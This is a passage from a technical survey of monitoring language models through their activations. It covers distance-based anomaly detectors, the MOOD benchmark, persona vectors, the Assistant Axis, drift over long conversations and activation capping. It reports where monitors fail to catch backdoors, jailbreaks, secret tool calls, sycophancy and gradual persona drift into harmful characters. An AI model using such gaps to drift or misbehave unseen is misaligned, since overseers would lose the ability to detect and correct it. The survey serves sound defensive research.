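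Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and the local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. Scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the average across all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models, and some detectors were perfect. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, although Llama had learned the second mode there. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average was close to chance for both models, at 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama, although both had clearly learned the second mode.

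The detectors' success depended closely on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, relative to the activations' overall spread. No detector did well where this separation was very small. This is to be expected of any method based on activations, but it means a model can change its behaviour through a shift too small for these detectors to catch. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging and concludes that models could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without being reliably detected.

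It isn't entirely clear what the successful detectors were responding to. Mahalanobis distance did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828 on Mistral) as on those where it didn't (0.790). It may have detected a different way of reaching the answer, as intended, or just a different kind of name in the prompt. The two are hard to tell apart here because the name triggers the faulty rule. Drift in a long conversation has no such trigger, so these results give little idea of how a gradual change would score.

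Data from the new environment helped, even without labels. One score combined the distance from the reference mean with the distance along directions in which the new data varied more than the reference data. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A company with logs of recent agent runs could compute a similar score, but it would first need to collect enough drifted runs.

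### Catching unfamiliar misbehaviour

A safety monitor needs to pick out unfamiliar conversations in which the assistant does something wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure whether distance helps with this. Commercial monitors have already been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. The test sets cover those seven, which include extreme flattery, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and secret tool calls by the assistant.

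The Mahalanobis detector measured each conversation's distance from the distribution of safe training conversations in the guard model's final hidden layer. Feng and colleagues multiplied this distance by a weight and added the result to the guard model's own score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice used none of the unfamiliar data. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B.

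| Monitor | Extreme flattery caught | Jailbreaks caught | Secret tool calls caught | Average over unsafe sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 49.9% | 46.3% | 2.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 58.6% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 53.8% | 64.7% | 8.5% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 59.9% | 70.0% | 2.2% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

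The averages include one set of familiar unsafe conversations, and every monitor in the table caught about 91% of those. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the guard model caught 31.3%. Mahalanobis distance raised this to 38.1%, a useful gain that still missed most of the unfamiliar failures. Perplexity did better on flattery, where many tokens are unusual, and worse on secret tool calls, where averaging over the conversation hid the few unusual tokens.

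The flattery test only loosely resembles the endlessly agreeable assistant, because the last reply in each conversation is extreme by itself, which makes it a case of local novelty. MOOD also checks that length and similar surface measures do not identify the test sets, so the benchmark excludes by design the problem that long trajectories pose.

The last column shows false alarms on Swahili conversations, which were machine translations of harmless English ones. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set cut the share flagged to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove harmless anomalies once they have checked them. This seems right for a distinct group such as a language, but less certain for changes that range from slight to large.

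A more basic objection concerns the guard model's activations. *Position*, a paper on supervised classifiers in out-of-distribution detection, argues that their features are unsuited to this task, because training on familiar classes gives a network no reason to represent what lies outside them. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in the guard model's activations, where familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with extreme flattery fell along it too, which may be why distance added little there. Even so, the guard model's activations worked better than those of a model with only pretraining, perhaps because general features include many distinctions that are irrelevant to the task.

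The evidence on model size is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that monitors combining a guard model with an outlier score improved steadily from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in line with the trend from 2022. Johnston and colleagues found the opposite when they compared Llama with the less capable Mistral, but a comparison of two models with different training histories can't establish a trend.

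### Changes between layers, and angles

Min and colleagues measure how much each layer changes the activations. At the last token of a prompt, they subtract the residual stream after each layer from the residual stream after the next one. For each of these differences, they compute a Mahalanobis distance from 200 clean prompts, scaling each coordinate by its standard deviation and ignoring correlations. They then standardise the distances and combine them into a single score with a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. They expect clean prompts to change the activations in small, regular steps, and a prompt that redirects the model to cause a jump at some layer.

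They tested this on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the tests used backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker has trained into the model and can trigger with a particular phrase or style. Across 56 backdoor tests, the detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of attacks, depending on the model. These figures exclude two cases in which the model misbehaved even on clean prompts. The detector also flagged 92–100% of one type of role-play jailbreak, and every instruction to switch to another harmless task that the team had hidden in an email or a coding question. Jailbreaks caused the largest jumps in early layers, hidden instructions in middle layers and backdoors mostly in later ones, which is a good reason not to rely on a single layer.

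The detector runs once, before the model writes its first token. Running it at every turn of an agent run would take little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations, but Min and colleagues didn't test this. They also note that their score responds to activations that move in a consistent direction, not to activations that only become more scattered. A drifting conversation might cause either kind of change.

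*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses only the angles of activation vectors, not their lengths. It finds the direction in which the activations of 200 harmless prompts vary most, then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activation. It flags both unusually large and unusually small angles, because harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other. The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 across six versions of two very small models, and 1.000 for telling harmful prompts from harmless prompts that were worded aggressively.

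These results probably overstate how well the method works. The angles of the harmful prompts varied five to nine times less than those of the harmless ones, and Llorente-Saguer suggests that the harmful prompts share a narrow template, which the detector may have recognised. He also used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer, although every layer scored above 0.88. He got the best results from the ten directions in which harmless prompts vary most, whereas Min and colleagues found the clearest anomalies in coordinates that hardly vary at all. A developer who keeps only the directions with the most variation to simplify the calculation could therefore discard the signal that Min and colleagues relied on.

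Ganguly and colleagues' full method counts how often a new text and the reference texts fall within each other's neighbourhoods, using vectors from three text encoders. It fits a model of normal counts to about 40,000 harmless prompts. They also ran it while a model was writing, as often as every 20 tokens, and it slowed the system by less than 6%. The added computation is therefore unlikely to prevent repeated scoring during a long trajectory.

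### Scoring a run as it unfolds

Robot runs allow a direct test of distance over time because each ends in a success or failure that anyone can check. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitored two models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements. At each step, the model produces one vector for each movement it plans. The team computed each vector's squared Mahalanobis distance from the fine-tuning data and kept the largest for that step. The detector raised an alarm as soon as this distance passed a fixed threshold, so in effect the alarm depended on the run's highest distance so far.

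Distance alone achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.58 to 1.00 across six real-world robot tasks with about 80 runs each. These figures are hard to compare between tasks because the measure depends on how many runs fail. Within tasks, distance tended to flag failures earlier than a detector that checked whether successive movement plans agreed, but it was less accurate overall. It often did better than that detector when the robot endlessly repeated a failed action, as language agents also do. A detector combining the two could miss failures in which the robot confidently stopped or ignored its instruction, and an agent that confidently works on the wrong task might be just as hard to catch.

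Two details may carry over to language models. Seligmann and colleagues fitted a separate mean and covariance for each position in the movement plan, and detection got worse when they used the same mean and covariance for all positions. They also kept the threshold constant over time because their runs varied too much in length for a threshold that changes with each step, and conversations vary even more. A constant threshold is more likely to flag long runs even if nothing drifts, because the highest of 10 independent standard normal scores averages about 1.5 and the highest of 200 about 2.7.

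A similar test for language agents would have to establish where each run went wrong. *MAADBench* (2026) does this for systems of cooperating agents by building tasks from smaller ones with known answers, so a program can label every step without human annotators and developers can rerun the tasks with new models. Activation distances could be tested this way if the models' weights were available.

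The reference can also come from the trajectory itself. TaskTracker (2024) compares a model's activations with the same model's earlier activations. An agent's monitor could store the activations from just before a tool result arrives and measure how far they move afterwards. Subtracting the earlier activations removes whatever stays constant, such as the language or the subject, so a conversation that has been in Swahili from the start would no longer stand out.

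Choosing which earlier state to compare against is hard in a long run. Suppose that along some direction the activations make a random move with a standard deviation of 1 at every turn, plus a steady drift of 0.1. Between consecutive turns, the drift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect. By turn 200 the drift from the start adds up to 20, but the standard deviation of the random moves has grown to √200, or about 14, so the drift is still only 1.4 standard deviations. It reaches 2.8 at turn 800. Ordinary trajectories also move away from their starting points as the work progresses, so comparing with the start still requires reference trajectories to show how much movement is normal by a given turn.

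### Why long contexts are hard

Changes in format can raise distances even when nothing is wrong, as the Swahili conversations showed. Min and colleagues report that a reference set of general instructions doesn't transfer to emails or coding questions, so they calibrated separately for each. A coding agent's trajectory moves between prose, code and error messages within a few turns, so a detector fitted on chat would probably react to those switches before it reacted to any drift.

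The direct effect of length is less clear. When Min and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into emails and coding questions, scores rose less for prompts that grew more, so length did not explain the detections. But each prompt grew by only one inserted passage, far less than hundreds of turns would add. Inputs that long may cause problems, since the probes of Kramár and colleagues and the recurrent models of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu both had trouble with inputs longer than those in their training.

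A reference set of long trajectories could fix this, but these are expensive to collect and supply fewer independent examples than the number of vectors suggests. Two hundred conversations of 5,000 tokens yield a million vectors, many of them nearly copies of their neighbours. Taking one vector per conversation leaves 200 vectors in perhaps 4,096 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from them has a rank of at most 199, so it lacks the inverse that the Mahalanobis formula needs. Min and colleagues avoid this by ignoring correlations between coordinates, and Seligmann and colleagues add a small constant to every variance. Johnston and colleagues tried measuring distance only along the main directions.

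Setting a threshold also requires long examples. With 200 trajectories, the top 1% consists of two, so the threshold depends heavily on which two they are. Dividing the reference set by length, so that a 200-turn conversation is compared only with others of about 200 turns, multiplies the number of trajectories required.

The Swahili result suggests that adding a few long trajectories to a large reference set might stop most false alarms. They would widen the measured spread in the directions in which long trajectories differ from the rest of the set. Suppose 1% of the reference vectors are displaced by the same amount in a direction where the rest barely vary. The standard deviation in that direction rises to about a tenth of the displacement, so the displaced vectors have a distance of about 10, however large the displacement is. This also reduces the measured distance of any other drift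 in that direction, including harmful drift that tends to come with length.

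## How is a character trait read from a model's activations?

Researchers can avoid the large reference sets that distance methods need by choosing a single direction in advance. They then need only the mean and standard deviation along that direction, and 200 conversations are enough for a fair estimate of both. The direction can also represent a trait, such as flattery, so a high reading shows what has changed. However, the reading misses any change in other directions.

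### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and several teams have since repeated their procedure. In this procedure, the developer asks a strong language model to write pairs of opposing system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, and the other tells it to stay polite. The strong model also writes questions that don't ask for the trait but whose answers could reveal it.

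The target model then answers every question under every prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for a total of 100 responses per trait. Another language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of models that write and grade short answers, keeps a response only if it scores at least 50 on both. Without this filter, refusals would be included as examples of the trait and weaken the contrast.

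For each remaining response x, let h(x) be the average activation over the response's tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the difference between two means:

v = mean of h(x) over responses with the trait − mean of h(x) over responses without it

The subtraction removes most of what the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which repeats the procedure for 240 traits, averages only over the assistant's response, so it excludes the vectors at the instruction's own tokens. But the instruction is still in the context, and attention can carry information about it into the response's vectors. A persona vector may therefore partly represent having been told to be rude, whereas nobody has given that instruction in a drifting conversation.

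The procedure doesn't seem to depend much on which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) used vectors to change a model's personality and scored the results on a benchmark. Vectors based on prompts from a very small model scored 8.93, compared with 9.60 for prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.39 for asking the model to show the trait.

Some traits are harder to extract. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits on two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil responses, so there was nothing to average, although a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model worked. Both models already strongly showed nine traits of a good agent, such as resourcefulness and goal-orientation, and adding the vectors for these traits raised the scores by an average of only 4 points out of 100 in one model and 2 in the other. Zeng and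 colleagues only tried to strengthen the traits, so it is unclear whether these vectors would detect an agent gradually losing them.

### How closely the readings follow the trait

To read a trait, the developer projects an activation a onto the persona vector v by computing the dot product a·v and dividing it by the length of v. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested such readings on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. They then projected the activation at each prompt's last token and calculated R², the share of the variation in the readings explained by the requested level.

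| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Of these traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is the closest to the endlessly agreeable assistant, and its vector was only moderately accurate. Karny and colleagues suggest that the hallucination vector did worst because hallucination is hard to elicit consistently.

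These figures show that the readings follow the trait level requested in the prompt, but not that they predict behaviour, because the readings weren't compared with the model's later replies. The team chose the layer that gave the best average fit on these same prompts, which probably makes the fit look slightly better than it is. Each prompt was three sentences long and came before any conversation, so using the readings on long trajectories is an extrapolation.

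Karny and colleagues made two observations that suggest this extrapolation could be inaccurate. Shorter prompts produced larger readings than longer ones with equivalent content. They attribute this to averaging over more tokens in the longer prompts, although their formula uses only the last token. They also needed complete, properly punctuated sentences to get stable readings, and an agent's logs and error messages contain few of those.

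The choice of layer and token also affects what a reading means. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used middle-to-late layers because earlier work had found them best for changing a model's behaviour, but they may not be the best for measuring it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) takes readings at the last token before the response and as an average over the response. A monitor could use the last-token reading before the model starts responding, while the average describes the response itself.

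Trait vectors can also overlap. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* started with nine traits but kept only three (sycophantic, evil and dishonest) that were roughly linearly independent. Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the vectors for sycophancy and warmth had a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving 10 units along the warmth vector would raise the sycophancy reading by 6. A monitor might then report sycophancy when the assistant had only become friendlier.

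### Building the Assistant Axis

A developer who doesn't know which trait will change can instead measure how far the model has moved from its usual character. Lu and colleagues built a direction to measure this in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They started with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and used a language model to help write five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. The questions were meant to bring out differences in character. One, for example, asked what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work.

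A judge model sorted the responses into three groups. In the first, the tested model played the role fully and didn't mention being an AI. In the second, it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes, and in the third it didn't take on the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the third group. For each role, they averaged the activations within each remaining group that had at least ten responses, so one role could produce two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

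They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component had roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other.

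To locate the ordinary assistant, Lu and colleagues collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions without assigning the model a role. The average of these responses was only 3% of the roles' range from one end of the first component. On the other nine components they checked, it was much nearer the middle. The analysis had used only the role-playing responses, so the method did not guarantee this result. This is good evidence that characters inside these models differ largely in how much they resemble the default assistant.

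Lu and colleagues nevertheless define the Assistant Axis more simply:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully role-played characters

They prefer the difference vector to the first principal component because it points from the role-played characters to the default assistant by definition, whereas a principal component has no guaranteed meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of their models, the first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default assistant wasn't at either end. In the three main models, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions. But they still give different measurements. At a similarity of 0.71, moving 10 units along the first component changes the reading along the difference vector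 by only about 7.

### A three-turn example

To follow a trajectory, the developer averages the projection over the tokens of each of the assistant's turns. If turn t has n tokens with activations h₁, …, hₙ, and v is the Assistant Axis, the reading is

p(t) = (1/n) · (h₁·v + … + hₙ·v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Higher values are closer to the default assistant.

For example, suppose activations have only three coordinates, the default assistant's mean is (8, 9, 2), and the mean of the role-played characters is (5, 5, 2). The axis is the difference, (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). On this scale, the default assistant has a reading of 0.6 · 8 + 0.8 · 9 = 12, and the average character has a reading of 7. The table tracks a conversation with two tokens per turn.

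| Turn | Activations | Projection of each token | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 5, 1) and (10, 10, 3) | 10 and 14 | 12 |
| 2 | (5, 10, 1) and (5, 5, 3) | 11 and 7 | 9 |
| 3 | (0, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 4) | 8 and 4 | 6 |

The conversation starts at the default assistant's reading and ends slightly past the average character's. A monitor should average over whole turns, because the change from 7 at the second token of turn 2 to 8 at the first token of turn 3 would look like movement towards the assistant.

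A reading of 9 is meaningless without the reference values of 12 and 7, which differ between models and layers. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, uses the axis that Lu and colleagues released for Qwen 3 32B. The study measures drift as the original model's average reading minus the adapted model's, so the original model's drift is zero.

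### What steering shows about the axis

A direction can correlate with a character without having any effect on it. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Lu and colleagues gave their models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still identified as an AI. When steered away from the assistant, all three models more often took on another identity. For example, when Qwen was acting as a debugger and was asked for its name, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

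They also steered the models towards the assistant and tested them on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, the jailbreaks produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. Steering reduced harmful responses significantly. In most cases, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

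This is strong evidence that the axis affects which character the model plays, but it doesn't show that the axis is the only direction that does, or the best one to measure. Steering with the first principal component had similar effects, even though it points in a noticeably different direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction, from role-play to the assistant, only as a measuring scale and doesn't claim it is unique. Its experiments suggest that models separate the assistant from role-played characters partly in the same way they separate it from stories. If so, the reading could fall because a user asked for a short story, even though the assistant's character hasn't changed.

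A shift along the axis may also be unrelated to the behaviour that concerns the developer. In *Social Priors*, models adapted to descriptions of AI users shifted away from the assistant, but preventing the shift didn't change how far they endorsed the claims they had been adapted to.

### What the axis cannot measure

The largest limitation is that the reading doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to the trait direction. If a fourth turn in the example had an average activation of (8, 9, 50), its reading would be 12, the same as the default assistant's, although the activation is 48 units from the default mean.

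Activations in real chats vary mostly in directions that have little to do with character. Lu and colleagues measured this on 18,777 assistant responses from public chats. The components they had found by comparing roles explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. A typical response's deviation from the average was therefore 1.4 to 2.0 times as large outside these components as within them. The Assistant Axis is a single direction, so it presumably explains less of the variance than all the components together, and a trajectory's activations can change a lot without moving along it.

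Lu and colleagues think the remaining 66% to 81% of the variance probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. A monitor of character should ignore a change of subject, so this figure doesn't measure how much drift the axis misses. But coordinates with little variance can still matter, as they did for Min and colleagues, so a harmful change could be small and lie outside the components.

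The axis also can't distinguish between characters at the same distance from the assistant. In Lu and colleagues' example, an angel and a demon have similar readings but differ in how often they go along with harmful requests. Persona vectors for particular traits could help, although Lu and colleagues warn that some aspects of a character may not correspond to any direction.

The axis could easily miss the assistant that agrees with its user two hundred times, because that assistant may sound ordinary throughout. A sycophancy vector is more promising if the monitor averages its readings over the whole conversation, as with the distance methods. Even then, the readings may be ambiguous when the user is right, because the vector comes from contrasting flattering answers with candid ones, and agreeing with a correct user is both agreeable and candid.

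All these readings also depend on a direction keeping the same meaning throughout a trajectory. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that trait vectors differ with the character a model is playing, so the readings may become less accurate just as the model drifts.

### When the directions form

Character directions exist long before a model is trained as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Models at this stage haven't learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text, for example after Alex finds a neighbour's lost wallet. The traits they studied were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

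Trait vectors extracted after just 0.22% of pretraining already worked. The directions may form even earlier, but before that point the model couldn't write text coherent enough for the extraction procedure. Evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, even though the directions kept changing. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a movement of 10 along the final direction would change the reading on an early vector by about 3. An old vector can therefore change a model's behaviour but be a poor way to measure it, so a developer who trains a model further should extract its vectors again.

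The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available version was 1.4% of the way through pretraining. One exception was the evil trait, where vectors from versions trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

The Assistant Axis also seems to originate in pretraining. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma 2 27B before and after post-training and found that the two versions' vectors for the same role had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Both versions processed the same responses, which the post-trained model had written, so the similarity shows only that they represent a given text in almost the same way, not that the earlier version would have produced those characters itself.

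Steering provides more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models, added it to the same models before post-training, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more supportive and professional roles and fewer religious ones. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, suggests that the assistant may have inherited traits from the therapists, consultants and coaches in its training text. Lu and colleagues think that other associations, such as being an AI, came later, in post-training. The axis would then combine professional helpfulness with being an AI, and a single reading couldn't show which of the two a drifting assistant had lost.

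## What do these readings show over the course of a conversation?

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three models. In all three, readings on the Assistant Axis stayed near the default assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, and fell when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The cause of the fall is less certain, because the readings could fall this way if the user's messages became steadily more intimate or if the model gradually lost its character.

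### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

Lu and colleagues had a strong language model play the user in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain they wrote five user characters with short backstories, and a language model generated 20 topics per character, for 100 conversations per domain. The tested model received no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with three models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the results wouldn't depend on the habits of one. Pairing each of these with each of three tested models gave 3,600 conversations in total. People checked all the transcripts for naturalness.

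The readings, averaged across conversations at each turn, drifted slightly in coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy, they ended much lower. This happened with every tested model and every simulated user.

Researchers had already seen models lose a character assigned by a system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself. They attributed the drift to the model's attention to the system prompt weakening as the conversation grew. That can't explain the newer curves, because those conversations had no system prompt and the character that shifted was the default one from training.

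Each point on the curves is an average over only the conversations that lasted that long, so the later points come from a different mix of conversations. This probably matters little, because most conversations must have run close to the length limit. Lu and colleagues collected about 15,000 user messages per tested model from 1,200 conversations, an average of about 12.5 per conversation.

The other problem is that a smooth average can hide sudden changes. If every conversation dropped from 12 to 7 in a single turn, but at a different turn each time, the average would still decline gradually. Anthropic describes the models as drifting steadily away from the assistant, but the average curves don't establish that any single conversation drifts this way. Some of the case studies do show a slow decline.

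### How much depends on the latest message

To find out what affected the readings, Lu and colleagues tested how well each user message predicted the reading of the assistant's next response. They converted the messages into embeddings, vectors from a separate small model that represent the meaning of a text, and made the predictions with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in the reading, but only 10% of the variation in its change from the previous response.

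Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message rather than on its previous position. They add that the message depends on the conversation so far.

If they are right, the curve could fall even if the model carried nothing over from earlier turns. Suppose the reading is 12 after any practical message and 7 after any emotional one, and that 10% of messages are emotional at the first turn and 80% at the fifteenth. The average reading then falls from 11.5 to 8 only because the user's messages have drifted.

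The low figure for the change is compatible with this account, because a change between two responses depends on two messages and the regression used only the later one. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in the reading and the rest is random. The later message would then explain about 33% of the variation in the change if successive messages were unrelated, and 10% if their effects on the reading had a correlation of about 0.56, which is plausible for neighbouring messages in the same conversation.

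However, the figures would look much the same if the latest message had no effect of its own. Suppose the reading depends only on the conversation's overall subject, and is about 12 for coding and 7 for therapy. Almost any message reveals the subject, so its embedding would predict the reading well but not the random changes between turns. Lu and colleagues pooled the messages from all four domains, so part of the regression's accuracy probably comes from telling the domains apart. They also don't report using the previous reading as a predictor, which they would need to do to show that the message matters more than the previous reading. A better test would keep the last message fixed and vary the history before it.

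They also grouped the messages by meaning. High readings followed requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice. Low readings followed messages that pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded descriptions of its experience, revealed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for a particular voice would be a problem for a monitor, since asking for a rougher, more ironic paragraph is ordinary.

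### Whether earlier turns matter

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests that both the latest message and the history affect the reading. Qwen's reading dropped after it received a jailbreak prompt to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The reading fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. It took several explanations to return to the assistant's usual range. In half of the repeated runs, Qwen then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

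Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, tested the effect of history more directly. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin left the text unchanged but shifted the stored vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, only in the assistant's past responses. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. On 12 further questions, a judge model scored how closely the answers resembled the consciousness-claiming character, from 0 to 9. The edit reduced the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

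This is good evidence that a model's earlier responses can influence its current character through their stored activations, not just through their words. It doesn't show how strong that influence normally is. Attention carries the added direction into the current activations, so the edit may work much like ordinary steering. The experiment covers only one conversation in one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

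They also compared readings on the user's messages across two runs. In one run they capped the activations on the assistant's tokens to keep them near the default assistant, and in the other they left the model alone. The readings were nearly identical. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it processes the user's words. But the user's messages were the same in both runs, so the readings may just reflect that text. Under either explanation, a monitor should leave the user's tokens out of the average, or it will partly measure the user's character.

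If history matters, some characters may be harder to leave than others. Beckmann and Butlin propose that activations tend to settle into a few stable regions, including one for the assistant and one for an "evil" character. They cite a 2026 study by Ududec and colleagues in which models that had turned evil during a conversation were difficult to steer back. The insider-trading broker was easier to reverse, since ordinary questions were enough. It is still unclear whether real regions with boundaries exist, because a model could also return slowly to its default along a continuum.

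### From a low reading to a harmful answer

A fall along the axis matters mainly if the model then behaves worse. Lu and colleagues tested whether it does, using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of 275 roles and asked one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 openings. In the second turn, they asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They paired each opening with each of 440 such questions, which gave 1.21 million combinations per model.

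The reading in the first turn correlated moderately with the share of harmful answers in the second, with r between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude. The reported relationship is negative (lower readings went with more harm) and accounts for 15–27% of the variation between openings. Each opening's rate is an average over 440 questions, so a reading would presumably be worse at predicting whether a particular answer will be harmful.

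The role itself explains some of the remaining variation, as with the angel and the demon. Openings with high readings, near the assistant end, very rarely led to harm. For a monitor, a high reading is therefore fairly reassuring, at least for this kind of request, but a low reading is only a reason to check what character the model has adopted.

These conversations contain no gradual drift. The model moved away from the assistant persona because the prompt assigned it a role, and that role was still in the context when the harmful question was asked. An instruction to be a demon could both lower the reading and encourage harmful answers, without the lower reading contributing to the harm. To test whether it does contribute, researchers have to change the activations directly.

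### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the Assistant Axis. If h is the activation at a token, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is at least τ, the second term is zero and the activation stays the same. Otherwise, the rule adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

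In the three-turn example from the previous section, the scaled axis was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the last token's activation was (0, 5, 4), which has a projection of 4 onto that axis. With τ = 9, the projection is 5 too low, so the rule adds 5 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). The new activation is (3, 9, 4), with a projection of 9. The third coordinate is still 4 because capping changes only the component along the axis.

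Lu and colleagues capped several layers at once in Qwen and Llama, because capping only one layer had no useful effect. They tested several ranges of layers and values of τ on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks like those in the steering experiments, and on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its own summary.

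The team chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the effect might be smaller on new jailbreaks. A 60% reduction also leaves many harmful responses. If the uncapped models gave harmful responses at the 65–89% rates measured in those experiments, capping would lower the rate to about 26–35%.

Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of projections in the combined assistant and role data, which they say is close to the default assistant's average. A minimum at the average would also change many of the assistant's ordinary activations, perhaps around half. The benchmark results suggest that this does little damage, but they don't show that capping leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged.

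The experiment is strong evidence that activations along the axis help cause harmful responses to these jailbreaks. It isn't direct evidence about drift, because a jailbreak changes the model's character in a single message. Capping might also make a model safer whatever originally caused its harmful behaviour.

### What the case studies add

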